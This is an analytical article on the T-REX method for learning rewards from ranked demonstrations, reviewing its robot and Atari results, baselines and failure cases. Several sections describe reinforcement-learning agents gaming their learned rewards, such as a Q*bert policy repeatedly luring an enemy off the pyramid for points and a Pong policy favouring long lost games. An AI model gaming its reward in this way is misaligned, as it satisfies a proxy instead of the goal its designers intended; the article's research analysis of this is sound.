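GAIL does not use the ranking, so a Hopper policy can evidently outperform its best demonstration without that information. This may be because a Hopper episode ends when the robot falls, so a policy that copies a few decent hops and happens to stay upright longer than the demonstrator will travel further than any run it copied.

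For Hopper, GAIL is harder to beat than the best demonstration. T-REX went 7.0 metres further than GAIL in stage 1 and 3.2 metres further in stage 3, but fell 0.9 metres short of it in stage 2. Only the stage 1 difference is clearly larger than the variation between PPO runs. Unlike GAIL, though, T-REX did not have the demonstrator's actions.

T-REX also did worse on Hopper with better demonstrations. Its distance fell from 15.1 metres in stage 1 to 10.1 in stage 2, which added three better runs to the original nine, then rose to 15.8 in stage 3. The fall is about three standard errors, so chance in the PPO runs probably doesn't explain it. Chance in the reward training is more plausible. If Brown and colleagues learned only one reward function per stage, the one for stage 2 may have been unusually poor by chance, or the three extra runs may have led the network to reward a misleading feature.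 Repeating the reward training several times would show which. Until someone does that, the differences between the Hopper stages are weak evidence of how T-REX depends on demonstration quality.

### Faster versions of the same gait

Brown and colleagues also compared images of the HalfCheetah policies and the best demonstrations. The PPO agent that made the demonstrations first learned to crawl, and later began trying to walk upright. With stage 1 demonstrations, the T-REX agent crawled in a similar way but faster. With stage 2 demonstrations, its gait resembled that of the best demonstration but was faster and somewhat more stable. With stage 3 demonstrations, Brown and colleagues describe its gait as near-optimal, although it covered 72% of the distance that PPO covered when trained on the real reward.

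These are visual impressions, with no measurement of how similar the gaits were, but they fit the distances. The stage 1 policy may have stopped at 24% of the ceiling because it was still crawling, only faster. Its 46.9 metres is close to the 45.0 metres of the best stage 2 demonstration, which ranked only three places above the best stage 1 demonstration among about 100 runs. T-REX outperformed its demonstrations, but in stage 1 it did not find the upright gait that appeared soon afterwards in the demonstrator's runs.

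The reward may have favoured crawling because every good demonstration involved it. Alternatively, the reward may have favoured upright running, and PPO may have settled on a fast crawl before finding anything better. The images are consistent with both explanations.

### How much the control penalty could have mattered

The agent received the simulator's control penalty in addition to the learned reward. This penalty is a fixed weight multiplied by the sum of the squared forces at the joints, so an agent trained on it alone should learn to apply no force. The lack of forward motion in Brown and colleagues' check is therefore expected. To find out how much the penalty improved the gait, they would have had to train a policy on the learned reward alone.

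In Gymnasium, Hopper's penalty has a weight of 0.001. Hopper has three joints, each with a maximum action of 1, so the penalty can't exceed 0.003 per step. Brown and colleagues divided each reward network's output by its standard deviation, so the learned reward typically varied by close to 1 from state to state. The penalty is negligible by comparison and can hardly explain a fourfold gain in distance.

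In Ant, however, using full force on all eight joints subtracts 4 points per step, because Gymnasium gives the control penalty a weight of 0.5. That is several times the typical variation in the learned reward.

### How to read an extrapolation plot

Distance measures how good the final policy was, which depends on both the quality of the learned reward and the success of the policy training. To examine the reward separately, Brown and colleagues drew an extrapolation plot for each robot. Each dot is one run, with its true return on the horizontal axis and its predicted return on the vertical axis. Red dots are demonstrations, and blue dots are runs T-REX was not trained on, some of them much better than the best demonstration. Since the scale of a learned reward is arbitrary, they rescaled the predicted returns to match the true ones. A solid line marks the demonstrator's range, and a dashed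 line continues beyond it.

The red dots should rise from left to right, but this only confirms that the network fits its training data. Extrapolation depends on the blue dots to the right of the best demonstration:

- If they keep rising, the reward puts better runs in the right order, and a policy that pursues it has a reason to improve.
- If they level off, the reward doesn't distinguish good runs from excellent ones, and the policy may stop improving soon after it passes the demonstrations.
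- If they fall, the reward prefers worse runs.
- If dots with similar true returns are spread widely up and down, the reward is responding to something that the real reward ignores.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Preferences* (2021), a blog post about T-REX and D-REX, recommends looking for a strong correlation between predicted and true returns as a sign that extrapolation is likely. But the correlation can be fairly high even when the reward doesn't extrapolate. Suppose the corridor robot has demonstrations of 2, 5 and 9 metres, two unseen runs of 15 and 25 metres, and a reward that stops increasing after the ninth metre. The predicted returns are then 2, 5, 9, 9 and 9. Their correlation with the true distances is 0.77, even though this reward gives the robot no incentive to go past the best demonstration.

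A good plot is also no guarantee, because it shows only the runs someone chose to plot. A policy trained on the learned reward may reach states that appear in none of those runs, as happened with the robot arms Tien and colleagues studied.

Brown and colleagues report a strong positive correlation for HalfCheetah and Hopper that extends to runs much better than the demonstrations. The correlation was weaker for Ant.

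### Why did Ant fail?

In stage 2 of the Ant task, T-REX's policy covered 7.3 metres, although one of the 40 demonstrations covered 54.6. This is odder than a failure to extrapolate, because the policy could have done better just by getting closer to the good demonstrations. BCO, which tried to copy the best demonstration, reached 26.6 metres. The 28 extra demonstrations didn't help T-REX much, since its policy trained on the poorer stage 1 set had already reached 4.9 metres.

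Brown and colleagues attribute Ant's failure in stage 2 to the weaker correlation in its extrapolation plot. The evidence is indirect, because all three plots show rewards learned from stage 1 demonstrations, and in stage 1 the Ant policy beat its best demonstration, though only by a few metres. The paper has no plot for the stage 2 reward, which is the one that failed. *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown's 2020 doctoral dissertation, repeats the explanation without testing it.

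The best demonstration was at 30% of the PPO ceiling, so there was room for improvement. That leaves two possible explanations: either the learned reward was wrong, or PPO failed to maximise it. These correspond to the two sources of error in the theorem that Brown and colleagues later proved for D-REX. Comparing the total reward of the trained policy with that of the 54.6-metre demonstration, using the reward that the agent actually received, would tell them apart. If the slow policy scores higher, the reward is at fault, and if the demonstration scores higher, PPO missed a better policy that was known to exist. Brown and colleagues don't report this comparison.

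Ant's true reward suggests one reason the learned reward might have been wrong. Brown and colleagues ranked the demonstrations by true return but scored the policies by distance, and for Ant these can differ a lot. At each step, Ant's reward in Gymnasium adds 1 point for a healthy posture and the forward speed in metres per second, then subtracts penalties for joint forces and contact forces. With steps of 0.05 seconds, each metre travelled earns 20 points. Keeping a healthy posture for the whole run earns 1,000 points, as much as travelling 50 metres, while using full force at the joints throughout loses 4,000.

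The best stage 1 demonstration covered 1.56 metres, which earned about 31 points, so the ranking of those 12 runs must have depended mostly on posture and on how violently the robot moved its legs. A network trained on that ranking could learn to favour gentle joint movements and learn very little about moving forward, even though the robot's forward speed was among its inputs. In stage 2, the best run earned about 1,093 points for distance, so progress counted for more, but many of the 780 comparisons would still have involved runs in which the robot hardly moved. Hopper's ranking was a better guide to distance, because its shorter time steps make each metre worth 125 points and the deduction for force can't exceed 3 points over a whole run.

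The control penalty may have made this worse. Ant's true return already includes a deduction for force, so the ranking would have trained the network to reward gentle movement, and the agent then received the same penalty again during training. In the real reward, a fast gait makes up for the penalty. PPO's 182 metres correspond to about 3.6 metres per second, which earns about 3.6 points per step. In the learned reward, forward speed may have earned much less than that, while the penalty for full force was still up to 4 points. Moving slowly would then have been a good strategy, and Ant did move slowly in both stages. This explanation is only a hypothesis, but it would be easy to test by training the Ant policies again with a smaller penalty or none.

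## How did T-REX score on Atari?

T-REX learned policies that scored higher than the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games. Most of the demonstrations came from early in a PPO agent's training, so they were usually easy to beat. In a few games, though, the T-REX policy scored nearly as high as PPO trained on the true score.

### Twelve games from a PPO agent

As with the robots, a PPO agent produced the demonstrations while learning from the true reward, which on Atari is the game score. Brown and colleagues saved its policy every 50 training updates, used the saved policies to record 12 complete games, and ranked those games by score. For Seaquest, they used every 5th update instead, because PPO finds a good policy quickly. In Enduro, PPO scored nothing until after update 3,000, so they used every 50th update from 3,100 onwards.

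With the usual spacing of 50 updates, the 12 checkpoints probably came from early in training. In Schulman and colleagues' Atari settings, each parallel copy of the game runs for 128 time steps per update, with four frames per time step. Brown and colleagues ran nine copies. If they kept the 128 steps, the 12 checkpoints cover about 2.8 million frames, compared with the 40 million for which Schulman and colleagues trained. On the same assumptions, the Seaquest demonstrations all came from the first 0.3 million frames, and the last Enduro demonstration came after about 17 million. The spacing partly determined how hard the test was. With 50 updates between checkpoints, the Seaquest demonstrations would probably have been better, and the best one harder to beat.

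T-REX trained its policy for 50 million frames, or 12.5 million time steps. The figure is slightly ambiguous, as AdrianAbeyta's independent reimplementation, *T-REX-IRL*, sets the training length to 50 million time steps, four times as long. Even on the shorter reading, the T-REX agent in most games trained about 18 times as long as the PPO agent had when it produced the last demonstration. This doesn't make the test unfair, since the T-REX agent never saw the score. But the best demonstration shows how PPO performed after a little training, far below its limit.

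### The eight scores

The T-REX scores below are averages over 30 games, played by the best of three policies trained with different seeds.

| Game | Best demonstration | Average demonstration | T-REX | T-REX relative to best demonstration | BCO | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 686.0 | 3,335.7 | 2.5 times | 568 | 355.5 |
| Breakout | 32 | 14.5 | 221.3 | 6.9 times | 13 | 0.28 |
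| Enduro | 84 | 39.8 | 586.8 | 7.0 times | 8 | 0.28 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 6,742.0 | 0 | 0 | 2,167 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −15.6 | −2.0 | 4 points better | −21 | −21 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 627 | 32,345.8 | 40 times | 150 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 373.3 | 747.3 | 1.2 times | 0 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 332.9 | 1,032.5 | 1.7 times | 88 | 370.2 |

T-REX more than doubled the best demonstration's score in four games. The largest gain, in Q*bert, is the hardest to interpret. The policy found a repeatable way to score points that appears in none of the demonstrations, and the learned reward extrapolated poorly. Beam Rider, Breakout and Enduro are clearer successes, because Brown and colleagues found that predicted returns kept tracking true returns beyond the range of the demonstrations.

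T-REX also beat the best demonstration in Space Invaders and Seaquest, but by less. The Seaquest policy scored 147 points more than the best demonstration, and the Pong policy still lost by an average of two points. Brown and colleagues give standard deviations for the MuJoCo robots but not for Atari, so it's hard to say whether the small gains in Seaquest and Pong would recur if the experiment were repeated.

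T-REX also outscored both BCO and GAIL in every game except Hero, but this means little because the baselines barely learned to play. GAIL did worse than random button-pressing in six of the eight games, and BCO did so in four, based on the random-agent scores in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025).

Brown and colleagues gave the GAIL baseline ten games from the checkpoint that had produced the best demonstration, because GAIL performed badly with poor ones. They also tuned its settings on expert games of Breakout and Pong. The BCO baseline received the same 12 demonstrations as T-REX, and restricting it to the better ones did not improve its scores. GAIL's failure fits earlier work they cite, in which IRL methods failed on Atari even with near-optimal demonstrations. This failure leaves T-REX without a serious competitor in the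 table, so comparing it with the best demonstration is more informative.

### Compared with PPO on the true score

For the MuJoCo robots, but not for the Atari games, Brown and colleagues reported how well PPO did when it trained on the real reward. Schulman and colleagues published PPO scores for all of these Atari games except Hero, averaged over the last 100 episodes of training and three seeds.

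| Game | PPO on the true score | Best demonstration as a share of PPO | T-REX as a share of PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,590 | 84% | 210% |
| Breakout | 274.8 | 12% | 81% |
| Enduro | 758.3 | 11% | 77% |
| Pong | 20.7 | – | – |
| Q*bert | 14,293 | 6% | 226% |
| Seaquest | 1,204.5 | 50% | 62% |
| Space Invaders | 942.5 | 64% | 110% |

T-REX's results on Breakout and Enduro look impressive next to those of PPO trained on the true score. The best demonstrations reached about an eighth of PPO's score on Breakout and a ninth on Enduro, but T-REX reached roughly four-fifths on both without seeing the score during policy training. Its Pong result looks much worse in this comparison than it did beside the demonstrations, because PPO wins almost every point while T-REX narrowly loses.

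The table also helps explain why the gains differ so much. T-REX could score 7 times as high as the best demonstration in Breakout because PPO could improve on that demonstration by as much. In Space Invaders, PPO reached only 1.6 times the best demonstration's score, and T-REX slightly exceeded that. The ranking of games by gain over the best demonstration therefore reflects when Brown and colleagues stopped recording demonstrations as much as it reflects the quality of the learned rewards.

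T-REX's apparent wins over PPO call for more caution because PPO scores vary a lot between implementations. *A Logarithmic Barrier Method For Proximal Policy Optimization* (2018) proposes a variant of PPO and reports a Beam Rider score of 2,809 for the ordinary version. *SLM Lab* (2019), which describes a software framework for reinforcement learning, reports 4,299 after 40 million frames. T-REX scored 3,336, about twice the lowest of the three PPO results and about three-quarters of the highest. On Breakout, T-REX scored 221, while the same three sources report PPO scores of 200, 275 and 443.

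The scores also come from different procedures. T-REX had 25% more training than Schulman and colleagues' PPO agents if "frames" means game frames, and its results come from the best seed instead of an average. A learned reward could still be a better training signal than the true score, since PPO often falls short of the best possible policy and might learn faster from a reward that gives more frequent guidance. Showing that this happened in Beam Rider or Space Invaders would require training PPO on both rewards with the same code and the same number of frames and seeds.

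There is no useful PPO score for Hero. Fujimoto and colleagues report 1,741, but after only 10 million frames and on a newer version of the game. The newer versions are significantly harder, according to SLM Lab's *Atari Benchmark*, partly because the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action. One of T-REX's Hero demonstrations scored 13,235 points, so PPO could evidently do far better than 1,741 in the version Brown and colleagues used.

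### Compared with human players

Fujimoto and colleagues also list a standard set of human scores. The last two columns below show the scores of the best demonstration and T-REX on a scale from 0% (random play) to 100% (the human score).

| Game | Random play | Human player | Best demonstration on the scale | T-REX on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 364 | 16,927 | 6% | 18% |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 105% | 763% |
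| Enduro | 0 | 861 | 10% | 68% |
| Hero | 1,027 | 30,826 | 41% | −3% |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 42% | 53% |
| Q*bert | 164 | 13,455 | 5% | 242% |
| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Space Invaders | 148 | 1,669 | 30% | 58% |

T-REX beat the human score in Breakout and Q*bert, though in Breakout the best demonstration had already beaten it. In Seaquest, T-REX scored a quarter more than its best demonstration, but a human player scored 56 times as much as T-REX. PPO also does poorly in Seaquest, even when trained on the true score, so the learned reward may not be the main obstacle.

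Human scores depend heavily on who was playing, so whether T-REX is "superhuman" at a game depends on which human it is compared with. Ibarz and colleagues used recordings from an expert game tester who averaged 89,210 in Q*bert, nearly seven times the standard human score and almost three times T-REX's. The same tester averaged −8 in Pong, worse than T-REX's −2.

### Ranked games against comparisons during training

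Brown and colleagues also compared their scores with those of Ibarz and colleagues, who combined demonstrations with comparisons made during training. The two experiments share seven games.

| Game | Best demonstration given to Ibarz and colleagues' agent | Ibarz and colleagues' score | T-REX score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 19,844 | 4,100 | 3,335.7 |
| Breakout | 79 | 85 | 221.3 |
| Enduro | 803 | 1,200 | 586.8 |
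| Hero | 99,320 | 35,000 | 0 |
| Pong | 0 | 19 | −2.0 |
| Q*bert | 99,450 | 14,000 | 32,345.8 |
| Seaquest | 101,120 | 500 | 747.3 |

T-REX scored higher in Breakout, Q*bert and Seaquest, three of the seven games. Brown and colleagues mention only Q*bert and Seaquest in their text, but their table includes the Breakout scores. T-REX's demonstrations were 38 times worse on average, but the gap ranged from a factor of about 2 between the best demonstrations in Breakout to 169 in Seaquest.

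The better demonstrations were also harder to surpass. Ibarz and colleagues built on DQfD, which first imitates demonstrations and then improves by reinforcement learning. Brown and colleagues point out that DQfD, even when trained on the true score, beat its best demonstration in only 14 of 41 games. The number of games in which each method surpassed its demonstrator is therefore weak evidence of which method is better.

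Reports also differ on how much feedback the other method used. T-REX used 66 comparisons, and Brown and colleagues put the other method's total at 3,400. According to Ibarz and colleagues, its scores came from their full schedule of 6,800 labels, plus another 1,000 or so that the program generated automatically by ranking demonstrations above the agent's early play. By that count, T-REX used about a hundredth as many comparisons.

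But each T-REX comparison covers two complete games, while each of the other labels covers two clips lasting 1.7 seconds, so time is a fairer measure of human effort. Ibarz and colleagues assume that a person can label 750 pairs an hour, so 6,800 labels would take about 9 hours. Watching twelve Enduro games of 3,300 time steps each once at normal speed would take about 45 minutes. T-REX would still need only about a twelfth of the time, not counting the time spent deciding on a ranking. Nobody spent this time, since the labels came from game scores.

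Other differences could also explain the scores. Ibarz and colleagues trained for 50 million time steps, or 200 million frames, and used a different reinforcement learning algorithm, which can change scores a lot. They compared their results without demonstrations to those of Christiano and colleagues, who had used another algorithm and a similar number of labels. Ibarz and colleagues' score was higher in Enduro, at about 1,600 against 0, but lower in Beam Rider, at about 3,000 against 10,000. A gap between T-REX and Ibarz and colleagues in any single game could therefore easily come from the algorithm rather than from how each method learned its reward.

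Specific problems with the competing method, from Ibarz and colleagues, also help explain two of T-REX's three wins. In Seaquest, the player controls a submarine that must surface for air. Ibarz and colleagues hid the end of each game from their agent and replaced it with a small penalty. The agent could outweigh this penalty by staying underwater and shooting more enemies, and it never learned to surface. In Breakout, the automatic labels taught the agent to prefer poor demonstrations, which lowered its score.

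The comparison table lists the best scores in T-REX's demonstrations as 1,188 in Beam Rider and 33 in Breakout, while the main results give 1,332 and 32. Brown and colleagues do not explain the difference, but it hardly affects their claim. With the lower Beam Rider figure, T-REX's score would be 2.8 times the best demonstration's instead of 2.5 times.

### Learning from novice players

People are likely to play less consistently than a single learning agent, and different players may be bad at a game for different reasons. Brown and colleagues therefore tested T-REX on recordings of novices from the Atari Grand Challenge dataset of human play. For each of five games, they removed recordings with duplicate scores, sorted the rest by score and selected 12. They kept the training settings the same.

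| Game | Best novice demonstration | Average novice demonstration | T-REX | T-REX relative to best demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 875 | 439.6 | 6,869.2 | 7.9 times |
| Space Invaders | 470 | 290.0 | 1,092.0 | 2.3 times |
| Video Pinball | 4,210 | 2,864.3 | 20,000.2 | 4.8 times |
| Ms Pacman | 1,360 | 818.3 | 550.7 | 0.4 times |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,600 | 1,275.0 | 0.0 | 0 |

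Space Invaders provides the best evidence that T-REX can learn from people. T-REX scored 1,092 from novices' demonstrations, close to the 1,033 it scored from PPO's, even though the best novice game was worse than the best PPO game. In Q*bert, T-REX again easily beat its best demonstration, but it scored about a fifth of the 32,346 points it had scored from PPO's demonstrations in the main experiment. That suggests the higher score is not typical of the method in this game.

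The Video Pinball result is weaker than it looks. Random play scores 16,257 in the list from Fujimoto and colleagues, nearly four times the best novice demonstration's score. If that figure holds for the version of the game used here, random play would also have surpassed the demonstrations, and T-REX beat it by only 23%. In experiments by Schulman and colleagues, PPO trained on the true score reached 37,389.

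Brown and colleagues do not say how they selected the 12 recordings, so "best novice demonstration" means the best of those 12, not the best in the dataset. They ranked the recordings by true score, so this experiment tests T-REX on human play but not on human rankings. They attribute the two failures to the need to navigate mazes while balancing several objectives, such as collecting objects and avoiding enemies.

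## Which games failed, and what went wrong?

T-REX scored below the best demonstration in Hero, where a PPO agent provided the demonstrations, and in Montezuma's Revenge and Ms Pac-Man, where human novices provided them. It beat the best demonstration in Pong and Q*bert, but the learned rewards in those two games were poor, so neither score is good evidence that the method worked as intended.

Brown and colleagues attribute the three losses to mazes and competing objectives. In Hero, for example, the player has to blow up walls, rescue people and destroy enemies. Such complexity could make the learned reward inaccurate, or it could stop PPO from maximising a good one. Training PPO on the true score helps separate these explanations. If PPO does well, the learned reward is the most likely cause of a low T-REX score, but if PPO fails there too, the low score is little evidence about the learned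 reward.

In the table below, PPO's scores after 40 million frames come from Schulman and colleagues, and its scores after 200 million come from *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), which compares a newer algorithm with PPO.

| Game | Random play | Best demonstration | T-REX | PPO on the true score, 40 million frames | PPO on the true score, 200 million frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
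| Hero | 1,027 | 13,235 | 0 | – | 31,967 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 2,600 | 0 | 42 | 2,368 |
| Ms Pac-Man | 307 | 1,360 | 551 | 2,097 | 7,041 |
| Pong | −21 | −6 | −2 | 20.7 | 19 |
| Q*bert | 164 | 800 | 32,346 | 14,293 | 14,554 |

### Hero

PPO can quickly learn to score in Hero. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, it averaged 2,596 points after 400,000 frames, less than 1% of T-REX's training. PPO also produced the demonstration that scored 13,235. The maze and the mixture of objectives evidently don't prevent PPO from scoring, so T-REX's failure is almost certainly due mainly to the learned reward.

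Hero's score of exactly 0 is also odd, because random button-pressing earns about 1,000 points and a policy that had learned nothing should do about as well. Hero has no negative scores, and 0 was the best average among three seeds, so all three policies must have scored nothing in every test game. Training had apparently steered them away from whatever earns points by accident. The failure recurred when Brown and colleagues learned a reward from crowd workers' rankings instead of the true ranking. The best policy then averaged 2.5 points over 30 games.

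Brown and colleagues found a weak correlation between predicted and true returns in Hero, and they name poor extrapolation as a likely cause of the failure. They don't describe what the policy did instead of scoring. A possible clue is the screen with the lowest predicted reward among the runs they examined, in which a bomb kills the player's character instead of destroying a wall. A low reward for that is reasonable, but the player needs bombs to get through walls. If the network gave low rewards to explosions in general, the best policy might be to stay put and never use a bomb, especially since the sigmoid makes the reward positive at every step the agent survives. Ibarz and colleagues saw a similar effect in Montezuma's Revenge, where human labellers marked down clips in which the character died, and the agent became passive. This explanation is a guess for Hero, because one screen isn't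 enough to tell whether the network gave low rewards to explosions in general.

Another experiment by Ibarz and colleagues is a closer parallel. They took the reward network from a successful run, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In Hero, the agent's predicted reward rose sharply while its game score fell, even though the network had learned from thousands of comparisons and agreed reasonably well with the true score. Ibarz and colleagues suggest that such networks can be roughly right about total points over long stretches but wrong about when the points arrive. For example, if the predicted reward rises just before a wall breaks, an agent could stay at that point and never break the wall.

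T-REX always trains its policy on a fixed reward, and its labels are coarser because they come from the ranks of whole games, so mistimed rewards are at least as likely. To confirm that the policy exploited the reward, Brown and colleagues would need to show that the policy had a higher predicted return than the 13,235-point demonstration. They don't report this comparison here or for the Ant robot.

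### Montezuma's Revenge and Ms Pac-Man

In Montezuma's Revenge, PPO does poorly even when trained on the true score, because points are so rare that an agent exploring at random almost never finds any. Schulman and colleagues' agents averaged only 42 points. Even after 200 million frames, PPO averaged less than the best novice demonstration. PPO would probably have scored close to 0 after 50 million frames even with the true reward, so T-REX's score of 0 doesn't show that the learned reward was wrong.

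A learned reward could still have done better than the true one here, because the demonstrations show a route to the points, and rewarding progress along that route would spare the agent most of the search. Brown and colleagues mention a method by Aytar and colleagues that did this with checkpoints from an expert's video. T-REX's reward evidently didn't help the agent in this way.

Rare points also make the reward harder to learn. Many snippets will contain no points, so T-REX often had to rank one uneventful stretch above another. Ibarz and colleagues found that label error rates of 5% to 10% had little effect in most games but did significant damage in Montezuma's Revenge. The learned reward may well have been poor, but the difficulty of exploration alone would have been enough to produce the score of zero.

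In Ms Pac-Man, poor exploration is a much weaker explanation for the failure. PPO trained on the true score reached 2,097 points in 40 million frames, about 1.5 times the best novice score. T-REX covered only 14% of the distance from random play to that level. PPO can evidently learn this game, so the learned reward is the more likely cause.

Competing objectives could explain why the reward was poor. Ms Pac-Man eats dots and avoids ghosts, but at certain times she can also eat the ghosts, each worth at least 20 dots. PPO receives those values directly when it trains on the score, but T-REX receives only the games' ranking. As Ibarz and colleagues point out, comparing 10 points with 11 produces the same label as comparing 10 with 100, so a network learns the size of the difference only if other comparisons reveal it, which is unlikely with only twelve games.

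The evidence for Ms Pac-Man is weaker than for Hero, because the PPO scores come from other experiments and Brown and colleagues published no extrapolation plots for the games with human demonstrations. Without one, nobody can tell whether the Ms Pac-Man reward was already wrong on the demonstrations or failed only beyond them.

### Pong

T-REX's policy lost at Pong by an average of 2 points, while the best demonstration lost by 6. According to Brown and colleagues, the learned reward function overfitted the demonstrations and gave high values to long games that neither side clearly won.

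T-REX could learn this from a set of losing games because of how Pong is scored. A game ends when one side reaches 21 points, and the final score, m, is the agent's points minus the opponent's. The two sides therefore play 42 − |m| points in total.

| Final result | Score | Points played |
|---|---|---|
| Lost 0–21 | −21 | 21 |
| Lost 15–21 (best demonstration) | −6 | 36 |
| Lost 19–21 (T-REX's average) | −2 | 40 |
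| Won 21–20 | +1 | 41 |
| Won 21–6 | +15 | 27 |
| Won 21–0 | +21 | 21 |

All of the demonstrations were losses, where a better score always means more points played, but among wins a better score means fewer. A reward for long games would therefore rank the demonstrations correctly but rate a narrow defeat far above a 21–0 victory, the same kind of failure as rewarding the corridor robot for leaning forward.

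T-REX compares snippets of equal length, so the network had no direct information about how long a game lasted. But an agent that loses narrowly keeps the ball in play more of the time, or at least concedes points less often, and snippets show that. The network could also have learned that winning points is good, because better demonstrations contain more of them, but the policy's score suggests that it didn't learn this well enough. The sigmoid also rewarded survival, which gave the agent an incentive not to finish the game.

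PPO wins almost every point when it trains on the true score, so the learned reward is at fault. The D-REX paper supports this with a PPO agent that Brown and colleagues trained on a reward of +1 per time step, without using demonstrations. It averaged −5.3, which also beat T-REX's best demonstration, so a preference for long games is enough to exceed that demonstration's score of −6.

Pong was also the only game in which D-REX failed to beat its best demonstration. The demonstrations averaged 3.7, so the demonstrator usually won, but the D-REX policy averaged −9.5. Most of the games D-REX trained on were played by a cloned policy with added noise, and the noisier versions probably lost. If so, D-REX also learned largely from differences between losing games.

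T-REX's small gain on Pong may not be reliable. With crowd workers' rankings, its policy averaged −13, 7 points below the best demonstration.

### Q*bert

In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes. *OCAtari* (2023) describes the aim as changing every cube to a target colour while avoiding hostile creatures. T-REX's policy learned the trick of repeatedly luring one of these creatures, a snake called Coily, off the edge of the pyramid.

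*Back to Basics* (2018) describes a similar trick in Q*bert by an agent trained on the true score. After collecting some points, the agent stopped trying to finish the level. It waited for an enemy to come next to it, then jumped off the pyramid, and the enemy followed. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for a new one, so it could repeat this. Brown and colleagues call the behaviour D-REX found in Q*bert a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points, and they exclude the game from D-REX's average improvement.

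The policy may have learned this trick simply because it kept the game going. Because of the sigmoid, a cycle that replaces lost lives would raise the predicted return under almost any learned reward. T-REX's reward is unlikely to have favoured the trick as good play, since it extrapolated poorly and did not reliably rank better games above worse ones. The agent that earned +1 per time step averaged 17,074 in Q*bert, about half of T-REX's score and 21 times the score of the best demonstration. The D-REX paper doesn't say whether that agent used the loophole.

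The scores also vary in ways that have little to do with the quality of the rankings. T-REX scored 32,346 points with correct rankings but 66,082 with crowd workers' rankings, about a quarter of which were wrong. How early PPO began exploiting the loophole, and how steadily it did so, may have mattered more.

The reward T-REX inferred for Q*bert was poor, even though the policy earned a great many points. The policy arguably met the demonstrator's goal, since the demonstrator was a PPO agent trained to maximise the score, but T-REX is supposed to succeed by inferring the goal from ranked examples. The method is also meant for people, and someone who ranked Q*bert games by how well the player recoloured the pyramid would regard an agent that spent its time killing Coily as a failure.

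Unlike Hero, Q*bert had a poor learned reward but a high score. PPO maximised that reward, and the resulting behaviour happened to earn points.

### What attention maps reveal

Brown and colleagues also checked which parts of the screen affected the predicted reward. They covered a 3-by-3-pixel patch with the game's background colour, recorded how much the predicted reward changed, and moved the patch across the whole image one pixel at a time. They then added up the changes at each pixel to make an attention map. They did this for the observations with the highest and lowest predicted reward in each game.

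| Game | Highest predicted reward | Lowest predicted reward | Areas with most influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | A shot destroys an enemy ship | An enemy shot destroys the player's ship | Enemy ships and shots |
| Breakout | Many bricks are gone | No bricks are gone | Bricks |
| Enduro | The car passes another | The car falls behind | The player's car, other cars and the roadside |
| Seaquest | The submarine is fairly safe | An enemy is about to hit the submarine | Nearby enemies and the submarine |
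| Space Invaders | All the aliens are gone | All the aliens are alive | Barriers and aliens |
| Hero | Hard to interpret | A bomb kills the character | The character, walls and explosion |
| Pong | Not described | Not described | The ball and, to a lesser extent, the paddles |
| Q*bert | The second level, where stairs turn from yellow to blue | Hard to interpret | Stairs |

The best evidence of extrapolation is from Space Invaders. No demonstration showed all the aliens destroyed, yet the network gave its highest reward to a screen with none left. In Q*bert, the highest reward went to a screen from the second level, which a player reaches by recolouring the first pyramid. The network had therefore learned something about progress in the game, even though its reward was unreliable overall. Brown and colleagues could not interpret the pattern of influence across the stairs, either for this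 reward or for D-REX's reward for Q*bert.

They conclude that the maps suggest the networks learned relevant features. However, a reward can depend on relevant features and still be wrong. The Hero reward responded to the character, the walls and the explosion, which all matter in the game, but the policy trained on it scored zero. The Pong reward responded mainly to the ball.

The method can't distinguish good rewards from bad ones, partly because it measures the absolute change in reward. A network that rewards the agent for hitting the ball and one that rewards it for missing could produce the same map. The patch is also small, so masking one part of a large object may change little even if the reward depends on the whole object. The maps show only two observations per game, chosen from existing runs. These observations may look nothing like what the trained policy encounters.

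### Five good plots and three poor ones

Across the eight games with PPO demonstrations, Brown and colleagues found that T-REX extrapolated accurately in Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders, but they found weaker correlations in Hero, Pong and Q*bert. They appear to have judged this from the plots, since they report no correlation coefficients. T-REX beat the best demonstration in all of the first five games. Among the other three, it clearly did worse than the best demonstration only in Hero.

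This pattern is weak evidence that a good plot predicts a good score. T-REX failed to beat the best demonstration in only one of the eight games, and by chance alone that game would be one of the three with poor correlation three times out of eight. The pattern is better evidence that beating the best demonstration doesn't establish that the reward was good, since T-REX did so in two of the three games where its reward was poor. If success required both a good plot and a score above the best demonstration, T-REX would have succeeded in five games instead of seven.

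## How wrong can the rankings be?

Nearly all the results so far use rankings based on the true return, which a real user would not have. Someone would have to judge the demonstrations by eye and would make mistakes. Brown and colleagues tried three kinds of imperfect ranking: a correct one that they scrambled, one based on crowd workers' votes, and one that put later demonstrations above earlier ones. They measured a ranking's accuracy as the share of demonstration pairs it put in the same order as their true returns, so random guessing would score about 50%.

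### Swapping neighbours

For the first test, Brown and colleagues sorted the nine stage 1 demonstrations for Hopper by true return, then repeatedly swapped adjacent demonstrations at random. More swaps generally made the ranking less accurate. Averaged over nine runs at each noise level, T-REX performed fairly well until about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order. Beyond that, its performance declined gradually.

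Nine demonstrations make 36 pairs, so 15% is about five wrong pairs. Swapping two neighbours in the ranking changes the order of only those two runs, so it takes at least five such swaps to produce five errors. These errors are mostly mild, because neighbours are usually the closest in quality. Swapping the best run with the worst produces 15 wrong pairs, or 42%, because it also reverses the order of each of them relative to the seven runs in between.

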